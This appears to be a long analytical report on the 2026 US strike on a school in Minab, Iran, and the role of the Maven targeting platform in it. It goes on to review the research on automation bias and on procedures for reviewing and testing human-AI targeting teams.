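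In July, Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* described CNN's finding that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that their intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly outdated. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. According to The New Arab, the warnings were part of the platform on which staff develop targets. Common Dreams describes messages to senior officials about the intelligence behind the target list.

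If CNN's sources are right, people with the authority to act on a correct machine alert received it and overrode it, which is not the kind of automation bias that laboratory experiments measure. A clearer display might not have changed their minds. The number of targets with the same alert also matters. If half the list had it, the alert did not help commanders pick out the one that was a school, and they had to choose between delaying a large part of the opening attack and going ahead with old information. CNN's sources describe this choice but do not say how many targets had the alert.

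US doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional step in which analysts check the intelligence underlying a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone started vetting them. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting would be unthinkable for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Maven's first director, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered into a dying career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

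A correct no-strike list, the kind of record behind the blue outlines on Maven's map, could have protected the school even though the target record was wrong. A former Pentagon official quoted by TribLIVE said it was well known that the list was out of date. He said work to update it stopped after the office responsible lost much of its staff under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Central Command's spokesman denied reports that the command had only one person assigned to the mission, but gave no other figure. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) later supported the account of the cuts, citing an unreleased Pentagon report. According to that report, the Pentagon's civilian protection centre lost most of its staff and abandoned a database of records, and was building an AI assistant meant to make the work faster.

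### Whether AI was to blame

Within days of the strike, many people suspected that AI had been involved. The Pentagon was publicly quarrelling with Anthropic at the time, and newspapers had reported that the company's language model, Claude, was running inside the Maven Smart System. Defense One (2026) pointed out in March that Claude looked like an add-on, since Maven had been combining data and assessing strike damage before language models existed.

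Albergotti went further in a report of 18 March, concluding that AI was not to blame at all. The report's sources, who were former officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign, blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings.

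Some of this is hindsight. Searching for one building is easy once everyone knows which one to look for. Software that ran the same search for 1,000 sites would find many shops, clinics and schools near military bases, and analysts would have to work out which ones stood on the sites themselves. But planners had years to do this, and the search takes almost no resources.

In September, Bloomberg published a different account, based on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review that the department has not released. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the review found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI all contributed. Erfan's title overstates these findings, which list AI as one of several factors. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven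 had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general who once ran Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. He did not claim to know the inquiry's findings.

The accounts from March and September conflict less than their headlines suggest. Relying too much on software is a human error, and Maven could have recommended the school without misreading any images. According to Defense One, Maven generates targets by cross-referencing open sources with closed ones such as the DIA's military databases. If the DIA lists a building as a naval facility, Maven can recommend striking it as one. An officer who finds the building in the official database and then sees Maven recommend it may think that two sources agree, when there is only one source, which in the school's case was years out of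 date.

The September account deserves more weight on whether staff relied too heavily on software, because its sources took part in the review and had six more months of evidence. But "overreliance" could cover different failures. Analysts may have approved Maven's recommendations without opening the files. Commanders may have assumed that the platform had checked how old its records were, when nobody had designed it to. Or the department may have cut analysts because it expected software to do their work. Each failure would need a different remedy, and only the unpublished review could show which happened.

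The known error at Minab was an outdated record that nobody re-checked against current imagery. There is no public evidence that a detector examined the school, let alone labelled it a military building. The strike is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of computer vision, but much stronger evidence that a person can approve every step in a modern targeting platform without seeing the evidence that would have changed the decision, in this case two satellite photographs side by side.

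### The inquiry and the law

Cohen reported that within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official replied that a separate investigation, led by an officer from outside Central Command, had replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time, but one of the sources said they could have.

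That officer submitted findings to Central Command in April. The US official said the delay since then was because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. At the start of July, AP (2026) noted that there was still no final accounting after more than 120 days. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported that members of Congress formally demanded the findings later that month. The closest thing to an official admission is testimony by Central Command's Admiral Cooper that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

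The secrecy may also have affected later strikes. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran from the same kind of records. Most targeting staff therefore did not hear the detailed account of what went wrong.

Politicians who defended the strike called it a mistake. Lawfare explains that this does not excuse it, because forces that fail to take the necessary precautions, such as keeping no-strike lists current, may break the law of war without intending to hit civilians. Human Rights Watch (2026) went further in March, saying that the investigation's early findings already showed a violation. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, instead set out the questions an investigation should answer. He also raises the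 question of why Iran had a school next to a military facility, though the school's location would not relieve an attacker of the duty to verify the target.

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares the Minab strike with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021 after the military misidentified them. Her comparison suggests that removing AI might not have prevented the Minab strike. AI may still have made a difference, because a faster system can turn the same weak records into more strikes in a day.

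Eight UN experts called for an independent investigation in March. By October, a UN mission had found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, EconoTimes reported. Fact-finding missions work to a lower standard of proof than criminal courts, and the mission's conclusion is not a verdict against any individual. In November, the first part of *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examined whether the available evidence establishes a violation.

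### What Central Command has changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more open-source information about civilian activity around targets and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

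These changes address the right problem. A comparison that runs on every target would have covered Minab whether or not a reviewer was suspicious, and open sources did list the school. Adding more AI after a case of reported overreliance on AI is reasonable, provided that the new software draws on evidence the old record didn't contain. Neither Central Command nor Palantir has published a test of how well the new software works.

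How much the software helps will depend on what people do with its flags. Suppose it checks 1,000 planned targets, ten of which have become civilian sites, and flags nine of those along with 10 percent of the other 990. Analysts then receive 108 flags, of which one in 12 is correct. A staff with several weeks could investigate them all, but one that had to deliver a target list the next day would be under the same pressure to override them as the commanders who reportedly bypassed the earlier warnings. The tenth civilian site would get no flag, and reviewers might take that as clearance.

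Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders still decide on strikes. Maven also cannot correct outdated entries in the official intelligence databases. This is a sensible safeguard against software rewriting records by mistake, but it means a correction can still be lost, as the analyst's note was in 2019. An analyst who learns from Maven that a listed barracks is now a clinic can take it off that day's plan, but unless someone also changes the entry in the official database, the next planner will still see it listed as a barracks.

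## Review procedures and training meant to counter automation bias

The usefulness of flags like Central Command's depends on the human review that follows them. A force can change that review without changing the detector, by deciding what reviewers see first, what they have to look up, who checks their work and how they train. Most of the evidence on such measures comes from students and other civilians doing short tasks.

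The hypothetical launcher detector helps show the trade-offs of each measure. It produces 288 alerts, 90 of them for real launchers. A careful reviewer who spends 40 seconds on each alert needs 3.2 hours, correctly accepts 81 launchers and wrongly accepts 40 other vehicles.

### Judging before the label appears

If an analyst records her own judgement before the label appears, any disagreement with the detector gives her a reason to look again.

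Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this design and two others that push people to think before accepting advice. In an online experiment, they showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times in four. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to either choose first and then have the chance to change their answer, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click to see it.

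| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped, but when the AI was wrong, people who used them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting half a minute.

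*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. Several varied whether people saw the AI's advice before or after making their own judgement. Doctors who saw the AI's reading of a heart trace or scan first were more accurate overall, but wrong advice misled them more. Among doctors who answered first, some held too firmly to their own answer when the AI disagreed, and some came to trust the AI too much because it had agreed with them. In an experiment with 40 people, a short time limit after the advice appeared made it more influential, while a longer look beforehand made people trust their own judgement. People who judge first therefore seem to need time both before and after they see the AI's label.

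Hiding a detector's label until the analyst records a first judgement only partly counters automation bias, because the box still shows that the software found something. A unit could also put boxes around some vehicles that the detector did not flag, so that a box no longer implies a target. If recording a first judgement takes 15 seconds, doing so for all 288 alerts adds 72 minutes, plus the time spent on the extra vehicles.

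### Naming a piece of independent evidence

Telling people to check an automated aid has surprisingly little effect. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events and told them which button to press. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The aid gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed an average of 3.25 of them.

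Some of the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and some had learned in training that they must check each one. Neither measure had a significant effect, although checking took only a glance at another part of the same screen. The software accepted the button press even if the student had not checked the instruction.

A stricter rule would require the analyst to cite evidence the detector did not use, such as "thermal image, 14:20, engine warm", before the detection can go to the next stage. No trial of this rule on military imagery seems to have been published. The closest support is a personnel-selection experiment, described in Romeo and Conti's review, in which people who checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions.

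Even a thorough check can fail to catch a machine's error. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people don't consult readily available evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. Both kinds appeared in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, in which Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Near the end the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students ordered the wrong repair. Four-fifths of those students had skipped at least some of the relevant readings, while the other fifth had opened every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong. A rule that requires people to open the evidence can help the first group, but it would not have given the second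 any new information.

The evidence must also come from a separate source, not from a Maven recommendation that repeats the official target record. At two minutes per alert, finding such evidence takes 9.6 hours for 288 alerts, or about four hours if the analyst does it only for the 121 she wants to keep.

### A second reviewer who has not seen the first decision

Skitka's experiment also compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs followed wrong instructions and missed unannounced events as often as the people working alone. Skitka and colleagues later published this result in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). The pairs may have done no better because people often put in less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites earlier work in which members of three-person groups made more than twice as many errors on a monitoring task as people working alone.

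The experiment is weak evidence against a blind second review because its conditions were very different. Both people watched the same screen and saw the same instructions, but only the "pilot" pressed the buttons, while the "co-pilot" had 75 multiplication problems to work through. In a blind review, the second analyst judges the image without knowing the first analyst's answer, and ideally without seeing the label.

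Suppose two careful reviewers separately judge all 288 alerts. As before, half of the 198 false alerts are absurd and half are convincing look-alikes. Each reviewer keeps 2 percent of the absurd ones, 38 percent of the look-alikes and 90 percent of the real launchers. If their errors are otherwise independent, both keep 73 launchers and 14 look-alikes, and they disagree about 67 alerts.

If the cell drops the 67 disputed alerts, it loses 16 launchers, but keeping them all also keeps about 51 false alerts. The cell can instead treat the disagreement as a sign that these cases need more time, and send them to a third person or wait for a new image. The second reading takes another 3.2 hours of labour, but it need not delay anything if both people work at the same time.

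### Holding the reviewer accountable

People who expect to justify a decision may check it more carefully. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, *Accountability and automation bias*, participants held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from 52 students in a simulated combat identification task. Students whose aid was right 60 percent of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80 percent of the time, but the difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

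However, accountability had no significant effect when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed it on airline pilots in simulated flights. In the personnel-selection experiment, telling people about possible system errors made them check more, but telling them about their responsibility did not. Romeo and Conti's conclusion that accountability lacks empirical support is too strong, because their review covers only work published since 2015 and so leaves out the 2000 experiment.

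Professionals may have less room to improve, since an airline pilot already answers for the aircraft, while a student has nothing at stake unless the experimenter adds a consequence. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but that may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable.

What analysts are told they must answer for also matters. Accountability for accuracy gives them a reason to open the thermal image, but they have a reason to skip it if they are judged on the number of targets processed. If investigators question people only about wrongful strikes and never about missed launchers, analysts protect their careers best by rejecting anything doubtful.

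### A hard stop for old imagery

People under pressure may ignore a warning, as the commanders who bypassed warnings before Minab reportedly did. A hard stop removes that option because the software will not pass a target on for approval if its newest image is older than a set limit.

The case for limiting the age of imagery rests mainly on engineering logic, since a limit does not depend on anyone staying alert. Almost any limit would have caught the seven-year-old imagery at Minab, though reviewers would still have had to compare the new photograph with an old one.

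The time limit has to suit the target. An hour may be too long for a truck and needlessly short for a bridge. The limit should also run from when the sensor took the image, not from the last edit to the record. Otherwise, staff could restart it by editing the record without checking any imagery.

The rule means waiting for a drone to arrive or clouds to clear. If it stops 200 targets in a day and the force can photograph 50, commanders will want an override. They may sometimes need one, for example when a launcher is about to fire on a city. Requiring an officer outside the targeting cell to grant each override would slow its use, and counting overrides would show whether the rule is still stopping any targets.

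### Training with a machine that fails

Trainees who have only seen a system work have little reason to believe a warning that it could fail. Bahner and colleagues told all their students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid failed to raise an alarm for two of ten faults for about half the students, and the experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had missed. The other students trained with an aid that worked perfectly.

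In the test that followed, the aid failed to report two faults. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent missed the first fault and 22 percent missed the second. Among those who had experienced failures in training, 18 percent missed each fault. The first group learned from one real failure what the second had learned in training, but in military use that failure could mean missing a launcher.

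The training did not reduce commission errors; both groups accepted the false diagnosis about equally often. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found the opposite pattern. Students who met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch more closely when the aid gave no alert. People seem to learn that a particular function can fail, rather than that the machine is fallible in general. Analysts therefore need practice both with false labels, such as a tractor labelled "launcher", and with launchers that the system has failed to box.

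Teaching people about automation bias also helps, but only partly. One group of students in Skitka's experiment learned about both kinds of error and how to avoid them. On average, they followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) write in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This fits Skitka's figures if "prevent" means "eliminate", since the students taught about the errors still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions.

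Bahner and colleagues tested only 23 students, all on the same day as the training, so they did not measure how long the benefit lasts. The failures used in training must also match the model in use, because an analyst who has learned that last year's detector confuses tractors with launchers may look for the wrong mistake after an update. CSET recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass qualification exams and that their units recertify regularly. A force could add new failures to the training at each recertification.

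Showing trainees too many failures can make them trust the detector too little. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do, and early bad impressions can leave lasting distrust. Trainees need to see both where the detector works well and where it fails.

### Patriot and AEGIS

Military organisations can train and direct their users far more closely than companies can. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a CSET study, compares how the US Army and Navy did this with two similar air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar. The crew can identify tracks by hand, have the software identify them and a person approve the launch, or let the software fire unless a person stops it.

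| | Army, Patriot | Navy, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Automatic engagement by default, under 2002 guidance | Several qualified sailors help identify a track, even in automatic modes |
| Training | Criticised for rote drills in place of judgement | Manual warns that identification equipment may malfunction |
| Known failure | Two allied aircraft shot down in 2003 | Airliner shot down in 1988 |

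Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that the Army's choices and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War biased Patriot operators towards trusting the system. In some of the 2003 incidents, the software was not in automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong identification. The Navy organised itself around human decisions, and its worst accident happened when a crew misread correct information from its system.

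Doctrine and training probably explain much of why the Patriot operators accepted what they saw, but not why the software was wrong. The Defense Science Board also found fault with the displays and software. The Army had a reason for its default because, according to its guidance, a ballistic missile leaves operators very little time to decide. A crew that expects missiles may reasonably prepare differently from one that expects aircraft.

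A 1991 Navy training manual, written after the airliner was lost, tells sailors to get as many air units as possible to look at a contact that does not return a friendly signal. If time is short, they must assume that the contact is an enemy. Sailors who follow this advice distrust the equipment but still identify the contact as hostile when time is short, so Navy practice was not simply more cautious.

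The comparison covers three shootdowns, 15 years apart, and doesn't count how often each service made the right decision. It is decent evidence that an organisation's habits affect which kind of error its people make, but it can't show that the Navy's approach leads to fewer errors.

### Too much doubt, and clicks without thought

Rules against commission errors often work by making it harder to accept an alert. Suppose a cell that looks for launchers requires an analyst to justify in writing every alert she keeps, but not those she rejects. She can still tell launchers from other vehicles as well as before, but she now keeps only 70 percent of the real launchers. She passes on 63 launchers and 11 other vehicles, instead of 81 and 40. Her share of correct identifications rises from 67 to 85 percent, which will look like success, but she misses 18 more launchers because the paperwork has produced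 algorithm aversion. Requiring the same effort to keep or reject an alert avoids some of this aversion.

The meal experiment may show a trace of this effect. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the published averages imply that when its advice was correct, people found the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time if they saw the advice at once and about 67 percent if they had to think first. These figures are rough because the averages were rounded, and Buçinca and colleagues report no significant overall difference between the designs. But a small loss on the many correct suggestions would explain why a large gain on the few wrong ones barely changed overall accuracy.

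More human checking is not always an improvement, and in some tasks people should not intervene. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the Navy instructs to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. No detector has proved reliable enough across all terrain and weather to justify a similar rule.

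Warnings and mandatory clicks become less effective when most checks find no error. If 95 percent of labels are right, 19 out of 20 checks find nothing, and the analyst can click "verified" in half a second without checking. Hospitals have a similar problem with drug-safety alerts. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of them. Many of the overrides were sensible because so many alerts were irrelevant, but people who see many irrelevant alerts learn to dismiss the important ones too.

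Rarer warnings are more useful. Suppose 10 of 200 labels are wrong, and the software can pick out 20 risky ones that include five of the errors. If it warns only about those 20, one warning in four is justified, compared with one in 20 if it warned about all 200. The analyst may then relax about the other 180, which still contain five errors, so a few random checks among them are worth keeping.

Users' opinions are a poor guide to which measures work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. In the meal experiment, people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. Users' opinions still matter, because staff who hate a procedure will find a way around it, and a targeting cell on a night shift has more reason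 to do so than a paid participant answering 26 questions.

### One detection in the cell and one in the gunner's sight

In the earlier example, the detector labelled a long vehicle in the snow "missile launcher". The satellite image is three hours old, but the cell's age limit for images of vehicles is one hour. The hard stop should therefore apply at the start of the review, so that a drone is already on its way to take a new image while people study the old one.

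The analyst first sees the vehicle outlined on the screen without a label and records "heavy truck, fairly sure", which takes 15 seconds. When the label appears, she disagrees with it and spends 40 seconds looking again, then two minutes finding a radar image from the same morning, in which she can't make out a launch tube. A colleague who has seen neither her answer nor the label takes 40 seconds to answer "launcher". They leave the question open until the drone arrives. The review takes under four minutes of work, much less than the wait for the drone.

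Doing all this for 288 alerts would take about 17 hours of labour. If the cell uses the radar search and the second reviewer only for the 121 alerts that the first analyst keeps, the total falls to just under ten hours, but nobody rechecks the nine launchers she wrongly rejected.

A gunner with three seconds to decide can follow almost none of these procedures. He has no colleague to ask and no second image, and the limit on image age is irrelevant to live video. The display could delay the label "rifle" by one second so that he looks at the man's hands first, but he might then have too little time either to judge for himself or to weigh the label.

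Most of an operator's protection against automation bias has to come before the mission. Operators can practise on clips in which the detector labels a camera as a rifle, and on others in which it draws no box around an armed man, filmed in the weather they expect on the mission. Their unit can agree in advance that a "rifle" label is a reason to look more closely and never by itself a reason to fire. Their commander can switch off the class names when the detector is performing badly, and review the recorded video with them afterwards to show them which labels were wrong.

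## Testing the operator and the system together

A unit that adds a second reviewer, or hides the detector's label until the operator has answered, has to test the operator and the detector together to find out whether the change helped. The detector's test score can't show this, because the detector hasn't changed.

### Why the detector's score is not enough

How well an analyst makes decisions with a detector depends partly on the detector's test score, but also on which errors it makes, how easily she can spot them and how hard she searches on her own.

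Suppose detector A labels 96 of 100 vehicles correctly and detector B labels 94 correctly. A mistakes four vehicles for similar-looking ones, and analysts catch one of these errors. B's six errors are mostly obvious, and analysts catch four. If the analysts change none of the correct labels, three wrong labels remain with A and two with B, so an army that buys the higher-scoring detector gets worse decisions.

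Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testing has focused on the technology's performance and reliability and not on how it fits together with its operators. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) likewise warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations.

### Person, machine, and both

A more useful test has three arms. Analysts classify a set of images without the detector, the detector classifies the same images alone, and analysts classify them with the detector's output on the screen. The invented results below are for 1,000 images of single vehicles, 200 of them launchers. The detector flags 180 of the launchers and 40 of the other vehicles, and the analysts see every image, flagged or not.

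| | Person alone | Machine alone | Person with machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 890 | 940 | 943 |
| Falsely flagged vehicles called launchers (of 40) | 14 | 40 | 24 |
| Correctly flagged launchers rejected (of 180) | 22 | 0 | 9 |
| Unflagged launchers missed (of 20) | 8 | 20 | 16 |
| Unflagged other vehicles called launchers (of 760) | 66 | 0 | 8 |
| Seconds per picture | 40 | under 1 | 25 |

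Analysts with the detector made 53 more correct decisions than analysts without it. They avoided 71 errors, mostly false alarms on ordinary vehicles, but made 18 extra ones. Analysts with alerts called 24 of the 40 falsely flagged vehicles launchers, compared with 14 for analysts without alerts, so the alerts caused about ten of these errors and the other 14 would probably have happened anyway. Analysts with the detector also missed eight more of the unflagged launchers, presumably because they searched less carefully.

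The person-alone arm makes this comparison possible, and the machine-alone arm shows whether the analysts' review is worthwhile. Here the detector alone found 180 launchers and the analysts using it found 175, a difference that would matter to a commander worried about missed launchers.

No analyst should judge the same picture twice, because she may remember it. Testers can give each picture to some analysts with the detector and to others without it, and have every analyst work under both conditions, in varying order. The pathology experiment did not vary the order. Launchers are far more common in this test than in real imagery, so testers should recalculate the results for the base rate of launchers they expect in real use.

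Time and workload matter because a procedure that works at 25 seconds per picture may fail when the queue doubles. Testers often measure workload with a questionnaire such as NASA's Task Load Index, on which people rate their mental effort, frustration and other demands of the task. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends measuring workload in both normal and abnormal conditions. It also calls for judging the quality of training on representative users rather than on engineers, contractors or hand-picked expert ("golden") crews.

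### Holding out whole regions, seasons and sensors

A drone that films one truck for a minute at 30 frames per second produces 1,800 nearly identical images. If developers split these at random between the training and test sets, the detector's test score will be too high because it was trained on images of the same truck. Analysts tested with the detector on those images will also score too high, because they will rarely encounter its errors.

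To find out how the system will perform somewhere new, testers have to keep every image from at least one region out of the training data, and do the same for a season and a sensor. Excluding these one at a time shows which change reduces performance most, while excluding all three together is closer to what happens when a force deploys to a new country in winter with a new drone.

*DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the Department of Defense's rules for operational tests of AI, requires an independent test set that shares no images with the developers' data and that the developers never see. The set must include both familiar and new conditions. Banning shared images is a good rule, but it is weaker than holding out a whole region, because two frames of the same truck a thirtieth of a second apart are different images. The manual also suggests measuring how much the test data differ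 from the training data, which would expose that problem.

Testers should report results separately for each condition. If a system is right on 95 percent of 900 desert images and 55 percent of 100 snow images, its overall score is 91 percent, which greatly overstates its accuracy in snow. Testers should also separate operators' results by condition. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends measuring users' trust across operating conditions and comparing it with the system's performance in each. Analysts who accept labels as readily in snow as in the desert have poorly calibrated trust, even if their average results are good.

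### Three hundred trials or fifteen thousand

To show with 95 percent confidence that operators accept fewer than 1 percent of the detector's wrong labels, a test needs about 300 independent trials, each with a wrong label, in which operators accept none. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of no acceptances in n trials would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at 299 trials. If operators accept one wrong label, the test needs about 475 trials, and if they accept two, about 630.

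If testers need 300 responses to wrong labels and the detector is wrong in 2 percent of cases, they must run 300 ÷ 0.02 = 15,000 ordinary trials. At 40 seconds each, these take 167 hours of analysts' time. Running the test separately in desert, snow, forest and city takes 667 hours in total.

Operators are unlikely to pass such a test, since the experiments on reliance found much higher error rates. More often, testers will want to estimate the error rate. In the invented results above, analysts accepted 24 of 40 false alerts, or 60 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 45 and 74 percent. If analysts accepted the same share of 300 false alerts, the range would narrow to between 54 and 65 percent.

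These calculations assume that every response is independent, but one careless analyst can produce many of the errors. A standard correction divides the number of responses by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of responses per person and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike one person's responses are. If ten analysts give 30 responses each and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, and the 300 responses are worth only about 77 independent ones. Testing more people is therefore better than testing the same few for longer.

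### Planted errors

Few forces will run 15,000 trials for every type of terrain, so testers plant errors in the labels. If one label in five is wrong, 1,500 trials give 300 responses to errors.

A test with many planted errors will probably underestimate how often operators accept wrong labels in service. Analysts become suspicious when they see an error every few minutes, but may stop checking when only one label in 50 is wrong, as Lyell and Coiera's review suggests.

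Testers can keep errors rare by spreading the work over more people. If 300 analysts each judge 50 labels, one of which is wrong, each session takes 33 minutes. The total is still 15,000 trials, but each of the 300 responses to an error now comes from a different person. Few armed forces could spare that many analysts, and half an hour is too short to build the trust that comes from weeks of correct labels.

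Testing at several error rates above 2 percent takes fewer trials than testing at 2 percent itself. Collecting 100 responses to errors at each of 20, 10 and 5 percent takes 3,500 trials. If analysts accept 30, 40 and 50 percent of the wrong labels respectively, they would probably accept more than half at an error rate of 2 percent. This is an extrapolation, but it would at least show that tests with frequent errors underestimate how often analysts accept wrong labels when errors are rare.

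Testers should plant errors that the same model made on other images, because invented ones may be too easy to spot. They should also plant omissions by deleting the box around a real launcher. The five reliance experiments did not measure omissions.

Units can also plant errors during normal work. Airport software similarly inserts a fictitious weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. In a targeting cell, the software would have to remove the planted detection as soon as the analyst had answered, or a fictitious launcher could end up on a strike list.

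### What the Pentagon's rules require

US programmes go through two main kinds of test. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system, and operational testing checks whether ordinary users can do their jobs with it in realistic conditions.

For operational tests, the Department of Defense manual requires testers to evaluate the AI model together with its users. Testers must examine whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it operates outside the conditions it was built for, and notice and react to unexpected behaviour. Every test plan must include a strategy for evaluating the human-machine team. The manual leaves the experimental design and pass marks to each programme, so a programme could comply without measuring how well people do the task unaided.

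The manual does not apply to generative AI, though an update was planned for when test methods for such systems matured. Its procedures therefore cover a detector that produces thousands of detections, but not a language model that summarises them for a Maven user.

The developmental guidebook covers people in more detail, and recommends testing what users know about the system's limits. It also recommends measuring their situational awareness with more than self-reports. It advises measuring how explanation displays affect decisions and mission performance, but notes that no ready-made measures exist.

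In section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress also ordered a standard framework for assessing AI models. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to fund more testing before that framework is ready, including tests in realistic scenarios under time pressure.

### Accreditation, and the British and NATO rules

NGA's accreditation scheme for vision models is narrower. NGA (2024) launched it as a pilot and said that accreditation evaluates the "methodology and robustness" of a programme's model development and test procedures. According to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024), the pilot aimed to set a new government standard for assessing how robust and reliable such models are.

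Accreditation can therefore show that a developer built and tested a model properly, but not that analysts make good decisions with it. People could overlook this difference because, as ISS Tracker reports, accredited models count as vetted for operational use and may give their makers an advantage in winning contracts. A separate NGA programme teaches developers and users to assess the risks of AI in imagery work, but training users does not show how they perform with a particular model.

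*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), a 2024 directive from Britain's Ministry of Defence, covers AI across the department and makes named senior officers responsible for overseeing its use. NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, call for testing and assurance throughout a system's life, partly through national certification. In 2023, a NATO review board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI. The directive and the principles are general frameworks, and neither sets an acceptable error rate for an operator working with a detector.

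### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The AI manual came from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees the testing of major weapons and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over badly tested weapons. Less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink.

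In his memo of 27 May 2025, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he justified the reorganization by citing an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require. He believed these made it harder to get the best weapons to troops quickly. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

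The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its breakdown by area adds up to 89 civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The land warfare team fell from 19 posts to four and had regained only one by January. Other counts of the original staff are higher; Breaking Defense gives 126 authorised posts, 106 of them filled.

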